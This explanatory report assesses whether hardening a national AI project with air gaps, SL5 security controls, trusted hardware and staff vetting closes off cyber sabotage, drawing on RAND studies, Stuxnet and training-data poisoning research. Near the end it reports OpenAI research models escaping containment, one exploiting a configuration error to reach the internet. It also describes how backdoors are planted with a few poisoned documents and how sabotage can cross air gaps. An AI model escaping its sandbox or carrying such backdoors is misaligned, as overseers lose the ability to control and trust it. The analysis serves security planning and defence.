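# Can hardening a national AI project close off sabotage by cyber means?

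## Stopping a rival AI project through software, and the case that hardening prevents it

The cyber option is a state's ability to halt, slow or spoil a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project through software alone. Interest in it rests on the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI system would give its owner a large and perhaps lasting advantage over other states. A government that believed this would look for ways to stop a rival that was close to building one. It could bomb the rival's data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where developers train and run AI models, but such a strike between nuclear-armed powers risks war. A software attack might achieve much the same at a lower risk.

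Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to reason this way and to threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They rank the possible actions by severity, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They want states to get better at cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to strikes. Sabotage through software may also go unnoticed, because developers cannot reliably predict the outcome of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and may mistake a spoiled run for an ordinary disappointing one.

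The rival, however, can prepare by disconnecting its computers from outside networks, buying hardware only from suppliers it trusts, and investigating its staff. If these preparations work, a government that had counted on cyber sabotage would have to choose between physical attack and letting the project go ahead. Both sides therefore have reason to ask how much cyber sabotage these measures would prevent and how much they would slow the project.

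### What an attack through software can do, and how it gets in

Security specialists protect three properties: confidentiality (outsiders do not obtain secrets), integrity (nobody alters systems or data without permission), and availability (the systems keep working). Attacks on an AI project differ in which of these they damage.

| Effect | What happens to the project | Property attacked |
|---|---|---|
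| Stealing | The rival copies models, code or research. Work continues at full speed, but the project's lead shrinks. | Confidentiality |
| Covertly degrading | Results get worse, and the staff do not notice or blame chance. | Mainly integrity |
| Interrupting | Work stops for a time and then resumes. | Availability |
| Destroying | The project loses code, data, models or equipment for good. | Integrity and availability |

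The boundaries are not sharp. Hendrycks and colleagues count attacks that make chips fail more often as covert sabotage, although these attacks reduce availability. The project has fewer working machines, and its staff mistake the failures for normal wear. Good backups can turn the destruction of data into an interruption. Theft does not by itself halt, slow or spoil anything, so strictly it falls outside the cyber option, but it often comes first because a saboteur has to know what to target.

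Hostile software can reach its target by four routes. The first is remote entry over a network, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found. The second is a portable device or file that someone carries in, perhaps an employee who suspects nothing. The third is supply-chain compromise, in which the rival tampers with hardware, software or data before delivery. The fourth is an insider, a person with authorised access who works for the rival, willingly or under pressure. The cyber option includes an insider altering training data or installing a program, but not setting fire to the machines.

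The research organisation RAND (2024) catalogued 38 ways to get at a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking. Others cover supply chains, human intelligence, physical access to machines, and less common means such as reaching into networks that have no outside connection. RAND warned that money spent defending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. The defender has to close every route, because an attacker needs only one.

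### Why protection against theft is not protection against sabotage

RAND's study, which supplies most of the vocabulary for discussions of AI security, covers the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It calls integrity and availability important but does not cover them. It also leaves out the poisoning of training data (planting harmful examples in the material from which a model learns) because a thief of weights would rarely need it. A successor, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, again with the aim of keeping a rival from acquiring them.

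Some defenses against the theft of a model's weights don't prevent sabotage. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a defender can hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves the protected system, and RAND recommends hardware that enforces such a limit. A saboteur may need to bring in only a small amount of data and take none out, so the limit would not stop them. Encrypting the stored weights stops an intruder from reading the file but not from deleting it.

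Some precautions against theft make sabotage more damaging. RAND advises developers to keep few copies of the weights and to store them centrally, because each additional copy could be stolen, but developers need spare copies to recover from an attacker who destroys data. At its highest level of protection, RAND also puts security ahead of availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. This rule is sensible when a leak is the worst outcome, but it can prolong every failure caused by a rival who wants to delay the project.

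Later proposals cover more than theft. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, called for a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage together (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The SL5 Task Force, a group of security engineers and strategists, has since published a first draft of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group names confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives, and observes that states have reason either to acquire a rival's capabilities or to prevent the rival from having them. The draft sets different building requirements for a facility that guards only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys than for one that must also resist sabotage. A project could therefore meet a demanding standard against theft and still be easy to disrupt.

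Theft and sabotage can also work together. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the firm Gladstone AI, describes a scenario that national security professionals presented in interviews as a real possibility. An American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. China copies what it needs, then deniably sabotages the laboratory's further work while Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence. The interviewees are unnamed and the scenario is hypothetical, so it is evidence only of what practitioners fear. It does explain why a leading project might worry more about sabotage after a theft than before one.

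### Air gaps, hardening and the five security levels

Hardening means taking measures that make a project more difficult to penetrate or sabotage, such as isolating networks, using trusted hardware, vetting staff and securing buildings. One such measure is an air gap, in which a protected system has no connection to outside networks, so data can enter or leave only by controlled physical transfer or through a one-way device. Neither an air gap nor careful hiring is enough on its own to harden a project fully.

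RAND grades protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5. For each level, it specifies a class of attacker and gives figures for the largest operation a system should withstand.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| SL2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
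| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or a single insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, legitimate access |
| SL4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

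RAND estimates that leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred operations of the SL4 kind a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. If a government regarded a rival's project as a threat to its survival, an attempt to stop it would surely be among that handful. The government might also spend more than a billion dollars, which would exceed the highest level RAND defined. That sum is small compared with the several hundred billion that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate a single buried data centre project would cost.

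RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the four below it. A system at any of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations of the highest class. This caution reflects wide disagreement among the roughly 30 experts RAND interviewed. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is best understood as a goal with a list of measures attached, which nobody has tested against the kind of attacker they are meant to stop.

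Nobody has built SL5 security either. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as special buildings and chips with the right security features.

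### Who owns the project, and how well it is protected

People discussing a "national AI project" often don't distinguish ownership from security. Three arrangements are possible. A private company can own its models and facilities and adopt a high level of security. In a public-private programme, the government pays for or owns part of the infrastructure, and companies do much of the work. In a state-owned project, the government owns the models and directs the staff.

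Nevo proposes a public-private programme. The US government would build small prototype sites and then full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars, own them, and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Harris and Harris leave open whether the state should nationalise the AI laboratories or hire them under contract. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, with fortress-like data centres that have no outside connection, hardware that investigators have checked for hidden flaws, background checks that can take months or years, and continual monitoring of everyone who passes them.

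Nationalising a project and hardening it are separate steps, and either can be done without the other. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches includes American intelligence agencies, even though they are state-owned and invest heavily in security. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft for private laboratories, with contributions from senior security staff at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

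Still, how far hardening can go depends partly on whether a company or a state owns the project. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the strongest that private employers can manage, and doubt whether it is enough without government powers. Nevo notes that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and falls behind competitors if it alone pays for strong security. RAND assumed that a leading model has to be available online, which makes isolation hard, but a state project with nothing to sell could disconnect its computers far more easily. A company could do the same once its best models were worth more for internal research than as products, the situation for which Thiergart and colleagues mainly designed their standard.

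Nationalisation may also provoke the attack that hardening is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait for the project to succeed. A secure company might cause less alarm than a declared state programme with the same computers.

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had announced a state-owned project to build the most advanced AI. The nearest thing in the United States is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. President Trump announced it on 4 October and said that it would consult AI companies among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is meant to coordinate federal efforts, but the president did not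 say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents, which falls far short of public ownership (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Some commentators want the companies nationalized, as Ackerman demanded at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* had argued the opposite in June.

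The Chinese state controls its AI industry more firmly, but it has not formed a single national project either. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that officials care most about wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", which fit a government that guides many developers better than one that has merged them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress as well. In both countries, a hardened national project is still something the government might decide to create.

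### The argument for hardening

The case that such a project could close off the cyber option has four premises.

1. A software intervention needs a path into the project.
2. An air gap removes the remote path.
3. Domestic hardware and strict vetting close the remaining paths.
4. The hardened project stays fast enough to matter.

Therefore little of the cyber option is left.

"Little" can mean several things, and the premises support some of them better than others. The most modest reading is that nobody can reach the project's computers over a network from outside. This needs only the first two premises, and it leaves a rival free to use insiders, portable media and tampered equipment. A much stronger reading is that no software attack of any kind can have an effect. For that, domestic hardware and vetting would have to work without exception, for years, against the world's most capable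 attackers. An intermediate reading is that some attacks may succeed, but too late or on too small a scale to erase the project's lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival.

The claim about timing is the one that should interest governments, because the attacker wants delay. Losing a month would matter little to a project that is two years ahead, but it could be decisive for one that is six weeks ahead. The fourth premise belongs in the argument because time lost to security rules counts in the same way. A project that loses half a year to its own precautions is set back as much as if a saboteur had caused the delay, without the rival having to do anything.

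Hendrycks and colleagues reject the conclusion. They consider hardening impractical, mostly because a data centre buried to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would be hard to cool and enlarge. A project defending only against cyber sabotage would not need to build underground. Their only point about software is that the builders "would still face the potent risks of insider threats and hacking", which denies the third premise but doesn't estimate how large those risks are.

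Some of the premises are stronger than others. The premise that software needs a path in is nearly self-evident, provided that "the project" includes everything it depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues mention cyberattacks on cooling systems and nearby power plants, which would stop the work without breaching the computers that hold the model. An air gap around those computers does not protect a power station outside it. The defender has to decide which systems to protect, and each one adds to the cost.

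The air-gap premise claims only that an air gap removes the remote path into a network. Air-gapped networks have still been attacked. RAND lists digital access to them among the known means of attack, and the standard example is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. An attack that someone has to carry across the boundary is compatible with the premise.

The case that hardening prevents sabotage depends mostly on domestic hardware and vetting, where experts also disagree most. RAND's interviewees differed little about the feasibility of ordinary hacking but widely about supply chains, human intelligence and physical access, the routes that an air gap leaves open. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted on the theft of know-how ranked human intelligence as the gravest threat.

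The disagreement about speed is partly about what the project is protecting. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would bind only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models, since most laboratory work needs no direct access to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two security levels to change how a whole organisation operates, because know-how, unlike weights, exists in conversations, documents and people's heads. Sabotage falls between these cases. A rival cannot use software to corrupt an idea in a researcher's head, so some of the restrictions on talk and travel would do little to prevent sabotage. But many people write the code and prepare the data for a training run, and a project that wants to guarantee the integrity of the result has to check all their work.

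## What an air gap removes and what still has to cross it

The second premise in the case for hardening is that an air gap removes the remote path into a project. This is true almost by definition, because a remote attacker needs an unbroken chain of connected machines between their own computer and the target, and an air gap breaks that chain.

Isolation also hampers attackers who get hostile software inside by another route, such as a memory stick. In an ordinary intrusion, attackers explore the network, send home what they find, and adapt their tools. They can wait for a good moment, check whether the sabotage worked, and try again if it failed. An air gap prevents all of this, so they have to know the target's machines well enough beforehand to build every decision into the software, and they may never learn whether it ran.

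How much the missing feedback matters depends on what the attackers want. Wiping a storage system takes little guidance, but covert degradation takes a lot, because the damage must be large enough to slow the project and small enough to pass for bad luck. Attackers would normally adjust the damage by watching the results. An air gap also makes sabotage less useful to governments as a threat. A government that cannot tell whether its attack succeeded does not know whether it still needs to consider bombing the site, and one that cannot call the attack off cannot offer to do so in return for concessions.

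An air gap rarely cuts attackers off from all information about the project. An insider can tell them what happened, and if the project releases its models, anyone can see how good they are. Malware that contained a capable AI model might also need less guidance from the attackers.

### The isolated network in the SL5 draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to outside networks and contains nothing that the public can reach. It holds the systems for developing and training the models and using them internally, and it may cover several data centres and city offices, joined by encrypted lines. An air gap in this sense separates the project's machines from everyone else's without requiring them all to be in one place.

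The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves, further isolated networks for work that needs direct access to the weights. That work is training a model, fine-tuning it (training it further), running it to produce answers (inference), and studying its inner workings. All other work, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, stays in the outer network. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but controlled interfaces let approved code in and let requests and answers pass back and forth. Attackers who took over machines in the outer network would therefore have a narrow, guarded connection to the weights.

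Thiergart and colleagues don't sort their controls by whether they prevent theft or sabotage, but the two columns below differ a good deal.

| Control | Against theft of the weights | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote entry and remote control |
| Weight enclaves | Keep most staff and machines away from the weights | Protect the weights and running jobs, but not code and data prepared elsewhere |
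| Only signed code in enclaves | Stops unapproved programs from copying the weights | Stops unapproved programs from altering them |
| Cap on outbound bandwidth | Makes copying the weights too slow to be practical | No effect |
| One building per enclave | Keeps enclave networks off long-distance lines | Hinders spread between sites, but one local failure can stop the whole enclave |
| Large transfers on encrypted physical media | Makes a stolen disk unreadable | Little effect, and each disk is a possible way in |
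| Two encryptors on each line between sites | Stops eavesdropping | Reveals altered traffic, but cannot keep the line working |

The signed-code rule does the most to prevent sabotage once an attacker has a foothold. Machines in an enclave refuse to run any program that the project has not tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The AI chips also check signatures, even on the small routines that make up a training job, and nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. A signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is correct. A saboteur who gets a subtle error past the reviewers will therefore get it signed. The rule also doesn't cover training data, because it applies only to programs.

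Rules are looser in the outer network, where Thiergart and colleagues let code run before it has passed full human review because researchers need to try things quickly. The code runs in confined environments with few privileges. The results of these experiments inform decisions about how to train the next model, so someone who corrupted them could lead the project to make worse decisions without entering an enclave.

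The bandwidth cap works by making the weights slow to copy out. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a figure, but at one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to leave. They note that the cap works only if the weights are far larger than anything the enclave legitimately sends out. To stay under it, they suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only combined results. This is sensible against theft, but it gives staff outside the enclave less evidence for noticing that a model has been getting worse.

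The rule on physical media has a similar drawback. Enclaves in different buildings may not have direct network links, so anything too large for the cap has to travel on an encrypted disk. Encryption protects the contents if someone steals the disk. But saboteurs have used portable media to get into isolated systems, as with Stuxnet, and a project that moves disks between enclaves every day gives them regular opportunities. The project would have to verify each disk's contents on arrival as carefully as it verifies new code.

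Every line between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The devices also detect changes to data in transit. They do not improve availability and may reduce it, because each device "fails closed", meaning that it blocks the line when it breaks, so a single failure can stop the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups. They are also unsure whether any long-distance line can withstand a state attacker, however many encryption devices it has.

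### Inside the perimeter

An air gap matters partly because hostile software is difficult to catch once it is inside a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that widely used security standards are a poor fit for data centres that train leading models, because they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving. Most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in such volumes that ordinary monitoring may be unable to keep up.

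The management network and the handling of checkpoints are two other weaknesses that bear directly on sabotage. Administrators use the management network to start, update and restart the machines, and an attacker who controls it can spread through the whole cluster. Checkpoints are copies of the unfinished model that the project saves so that training can resume after a failure. A tampered checkpoint would carry the damage into the restarted run, and the Foundation for American Innovation judges that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints from alteration. Defenders who suspect a problem must also decide whether to stop the cluster to investigate, which would lose computing time.

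These findings concern general standards, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft partly to fill such gaps. Still, much of the protection has to come from the perimeter, so it is important to know what passes through it.

### What a training project has to bring in

AI data centres often take in data from outside storage systems for training, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe in a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An isolated project can cut down such imports but not end them. It needs at least the following:

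- Training data, which developers collect from the web, license from publishers or commission from contractors.
- Outside code, because AI software builds on open-source libraries that many strangers maintain.
- Updates for operating systems, network equipment and chips. A project that refuses them keeps known flaws, and one that installs them trusts the supplier again each time.
- Spare parts, since chips, disks and cables fail constantly in a large cluster. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* wants the US government to map where such components come from and discourage buying them from China.
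- People, who bring in devices and take out knowledge.

Thiergart and colleagues prescribe that all data from outside, including code, configuration files, images and video, first enter a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic detectors screen the data and quarantine anything suspicious until a person decides what to do with it. The project records which version of a detector screened which data, so that it can scan old imports again when detectors improve. Text can be dangerous even if it contains no working program, because projects increasingly use AI models to review code, and an attacker can write text to mislead those models. Thiergart and colleagues worry particularly about a coordinated attack on software and training data together.

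A project can also decide how often to open the boundary. If it imports all its data once, months before a training run, it gives a rival fewer opportunities and has more time for checks. If it brings in fresh data and code every day, it works with better material but has to screen it in a hurry. A single import would suit a state project with a large archive, but it would work less well for researchers who wanted to use a technique published last week.

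Electricity and cooling also come from outside, where the air gap doesn't protect them. If a rival used software to shut off either one, the run could usually resume from its last checkpoint, so a short outage would set it back hours or days. Repeated outages or damaged equipment would delay it much longer. Guo and Tomlinson leave the systems that control power and cooling to a companion effort. Thiergart and colleagues require power equipment that keeps spies from reading signals off the supply line, which is a measure against theft. They still list as an open question how to keep sites from sharing power, cooling and fire suppression in ways that expose them. Generators and a separate control network for the cooling plant would help, but they would add more equipment to protect.

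### Poisoned training data

Training data is hard to do without and hard to check. An attacker can poison it without reaching the project's network, by placing material where the project is likely to collect it. The project's own staff then carry that material across the air gap.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned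 documents into it.

The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 600,000.

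Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. The same held when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

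Screening is difficult when an attack needs so little text. The 250 documents would come to roughly two megabytes. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27% of one common training dataset, more than a thousand times the share that worked against the largest models. Human reviewers cannot read all the data either, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 6,500 working years to read the largest dataset in the study, and leading developers train on far more. Thiergart and colleagues therefore make detectors the first line of screening, but they call robust detection "an open research problem" and consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They still require projects to use the staging area and to invest in better detection.

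The study was limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small beside today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The behaviours tested were also simple, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned examples.

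A more basic reason not to assume that 250 documents could spoil a rival's training run is that a backdoor counts as successful only if the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones. Souly and colleagues demonstrated a hidden flaw in an otherwise good model, and nothing in their results suggests that the poisoning would have slowed the project's training. To make a model worse at everything, bad examples would have to compete with good ones, and their share of the data might matter again, though the study did not test this.

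A backdoor also has no effect until its trigger reaches the model. Anyone can type the trigger into a model that is open to the public, but in a sealed project it has to arrive with a later import or turn up by chance in the project's own work. Cutting off remote control therefore makes poisoning less useful to an attacker, even where it fails to keep the poison out. The danger would be greatest in a project whose models write much of the code and run many of the experiments, because a model with a backdoor could then damage research that no outsider can reach. Souly and colleagues leave to future work the study of backdoors that make a model take harmful actions in particular situations.

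Defenders also have some advantages. The attacker has to commit first, as Souly and colleagues point out, and the defender can then examine the data and the finished model with tools that did not exist when the attacker wrote the documents. A project can favour older archives over new web material, though a patient rival may have planted text in the archives too. It can also reduce its need for outside text by having its models practise on tasks the project generates.

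On present evidence, poisoning can work across an air gap, but nobody has shown that it can reliably delay a project. It is better suited to planting a weakness for later use.

### RAND's design for a sealed inference site

A project that has finished training can isolate its model much more strictly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites at Security Level 5 that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and moves data through data diodes, devices whose hardware can carry it in only one direction. It calls for formal verification of the rules by which the parts exchange data, meaning a mathematical proof that the rules meet their specification. It also keeps the features of every component to a minimum, so that an attacker has fewer to exploit.

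A bandwidth cap slows data leaving an enclave but leaves the inward path open to a saboteur. A diode that points outward lets results leave and gives an attacker no way in, while one that points inward lets material enter but carries no reply. A site that answers questions needs a path in each direction, but two separate one-way paths still deny an intruder the two-way connection that most network attacks depend on, and each path can have its own narrow rules about what may pass.

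The design can be this strict because the software is fixed. RAND says that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make such sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity because cloud-based models raise concerns about security, privacy and control over data.

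In a 2024 study, RAND judged that Security Level 5 was not yet possible for AI. It now says that organisations can build these inference sites with proven technology, although its next step is still detailed design and prototyping. This does not mean that training at the same level has become possible, because researchers developing a model change their code all the time, and a site with fixed software cannot accommodate them.

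Sealing the site also doesn't keep out a backdoor that someone planted during training, because the backdoor arrives with the model. And RAND's stated goals for the design are confidentiality and integrity, which don't include keeping the site running. A rival who only wanted to stop the site could still attack its power supply.

### Four ways to isolate a project

How much of the cyber option an air gap removes depends on where the project draws the boundary and how often things cross it.

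| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | What a remote attacker can still reach | What the attacker can learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed site for inference only | Questions, answers and spare parts | Outside power and cooling | Very little, unless outsiders see the answers |
| Sealed training site with regular imports | Data, code, updates and parts | Power and cooling, and the sources of the imports | Little, until the project releases a model |
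| Training across several linked sites | The same imports at each site, plus traffic and disks between sites | All of these, plus the networks that carry the lines | Whether the lines are working |
| Commercial laboratory with a sealed enclave and connected offices | New code, data and results, often daily | All of these, plus staff computers and whatever staff prepare on them | A good deal, from messages and documents |

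The sealed inference site comes closest to ruling out cyber sabotage, but it is the part of the project that a rival has least reason to attack. A government that fears a competitor's next model wants to interrupt that model's development, and the inference site only runs finished models. Its security would matter more if those models were doing the project's research, but that research would produce new code that would have to be run and tested somewhere else.

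An air gap prevents remote entry to a sealed training site, but attackers can still sabotage it indirectly, through material that staff bring in or services the site depends on. An attacker who poisons the data or tampers with an outside software library cannot watch the effect and may wait a year for a sign of it. A rival that needs to stop a project within weeks could hardly rely on this. Attacks on the power supply are quicker and their effects are visible from outside, so they may be more useful, even though they only interrupt the work.

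Splitting the training between sites brings back some exposure to outside networks. The encrypted lines may run through telecommunications equipment that the project does not control, and an attacker who disabled that equipment could halt a joint training run without breaking any encryption. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by banning direct links between enclaves, which makes joint runs very hard. They concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules, and offer only a speculative alternative in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. Still, a project with several sites can survive the loss of one, and a state might accept the weaker isolation if no single location had enough electricity.

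The commercial laboratory benefits least from its air gap. A remote attacker cannot reach the weights in the enclave, but researchers write code and prepare data on connected machines, and an attacker who controls those machines can alter the work before anyone carries it across. The attacker would also learn from staff messages whether a training run was going badly, which is feedback the air gap is supposed to cut off. The laboratory could extend the boundary to its offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research know-how against capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures would take years to prepare.

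OpenAI, for example, announced in October 2026 that it would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training, after a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It set out the arrangement on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that research models now train without live internet access, in isolated computing environments behind network barriers, and that teams of OpenAI's own models test the barriers by trying to escape.

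OpenAI says it contains models at the research stage by keeping them in sandboxes, closed environments for running software safely. It introduced these measures because its models had got out. One incident in July involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was isolating risky work so that no single breach would open a path to the internet, at great cost and with delays to its research.

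Some measures that contain a model also help keep out a rival. If nothing in the training environment can reach the internet, hostile software there cannot send data to its operators or receive commands from them. But a project that blocks live connections can still import poisoned data, flawed code or tampered equipment, and OpenAI has not presented its measures as a defense against these.

The barrier is also not a strict air gap, because it depends on settings that can be wrong. In September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A similar error could not open a connection if there were no physical link. The isolation covers only one stage of a model's life. EconoTimes reports that once a model has passed OpenAI's tests, employees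 can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

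## Past attempts to sabotage isolated weapons programmes

Iran kept the control systems of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet. A program called Stuxnet reached them anyway and probably broke about a thousand of the plant's centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly created it to slow what they feared was a nuclear weapons programme. Stuxnet showed that hostile software can cross an air gap and do damage, but analysts still disagree about how much time Iran lost. A similar American operation against North Korea reportedly never reached its target.

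### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin extremely fast to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Industrial computers called controllers run them. Stuxnet took over some of these controllers and strained the centrifuges until they wore out or broke. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, describes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one interfered with the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the later one with their speed.

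The attackers needed years to prepare. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes a long period of planning and simulation under President George W. Bush, who wanted an alternative to both negotiation and support for an Israeli air strike. The earliest known copy of the malware dates from 2007, about two years before the large losses. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme (Lindsay and Kello, *A Cyber Disagreement*, 2014). That money may have paid for other projects too, but the figure excludes the staff, tools and experience that the intelligence agencies already had. The $300 million is 30 times the budget that RAND assumes for an SL4 operation and about a third of its maximum for SL5.

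The attackers also needed to know the plant in detail. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond point out that the attackers apparently knew which control equipment Natanz used, although Iran had never let international inspectors see enough of it to find out. All three worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that tracks nuclear programmes.

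Nobody has publicly established how Stuxnet got into Natanz. Albright and colleagues think it travelled on a removable drive, which Natanz staff may have carried in without knowing that their computers were infected. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's view that contractors unwittingly took it past the guards. Investigators later found copies at Iranian industrial companies that worked for the nuclear programme.

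Losing one way into the plant seems to have forced the attackers to use a more conspicuous one. According to Langner, the early version of Stuxnet spread only when an engineer opened an infected file, whereas the later one copied itself across local networks and between memory sticks. He infers that the attackers may no longer have been able to infect the computers of authorised staff directly. The later version spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. The air gap did not keep the attackers out, but the method they used to cross it a second time probably led to their operation being discovered.

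Natanz had little protection behind the air gap. Lindsay notes that the Iranians had left default passwords in place and had not fixed some publicly known flaws that Stuxnet used. Isolation may even have delayed the diagnosis. According to Lewis (2020), nobody considered a cyberattack partly because people thought an air-gapped plant was impenetrable. Natanz is therefore good evidence against relying on an air gap alone, but much weaker evidence that cyber sabotage would succeed against a project that also checks its code, equipment and staff.

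### How much time Iran lost

Albright and colleagues inferred from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran had at most 8,692 installed at the time, so it lost roughly one in nine. The researchers considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a certain one, because these centrifuges broke often and officials put normal losses at up to 10% a year. The disruption went beyond the broken machines. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 1,804 centrifuges in one section of the plant, and part of that section was still idle in August.

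The IAEA's cameras also recorded the repairs. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* describes workers hauling away crates of broken equipment over about six months while hundreds of new machines arrived. According to Ynet, a Western diplomat with access to the agency's confidential reports said the Iranians had replaced the machines quickly and were working to keep output stable.

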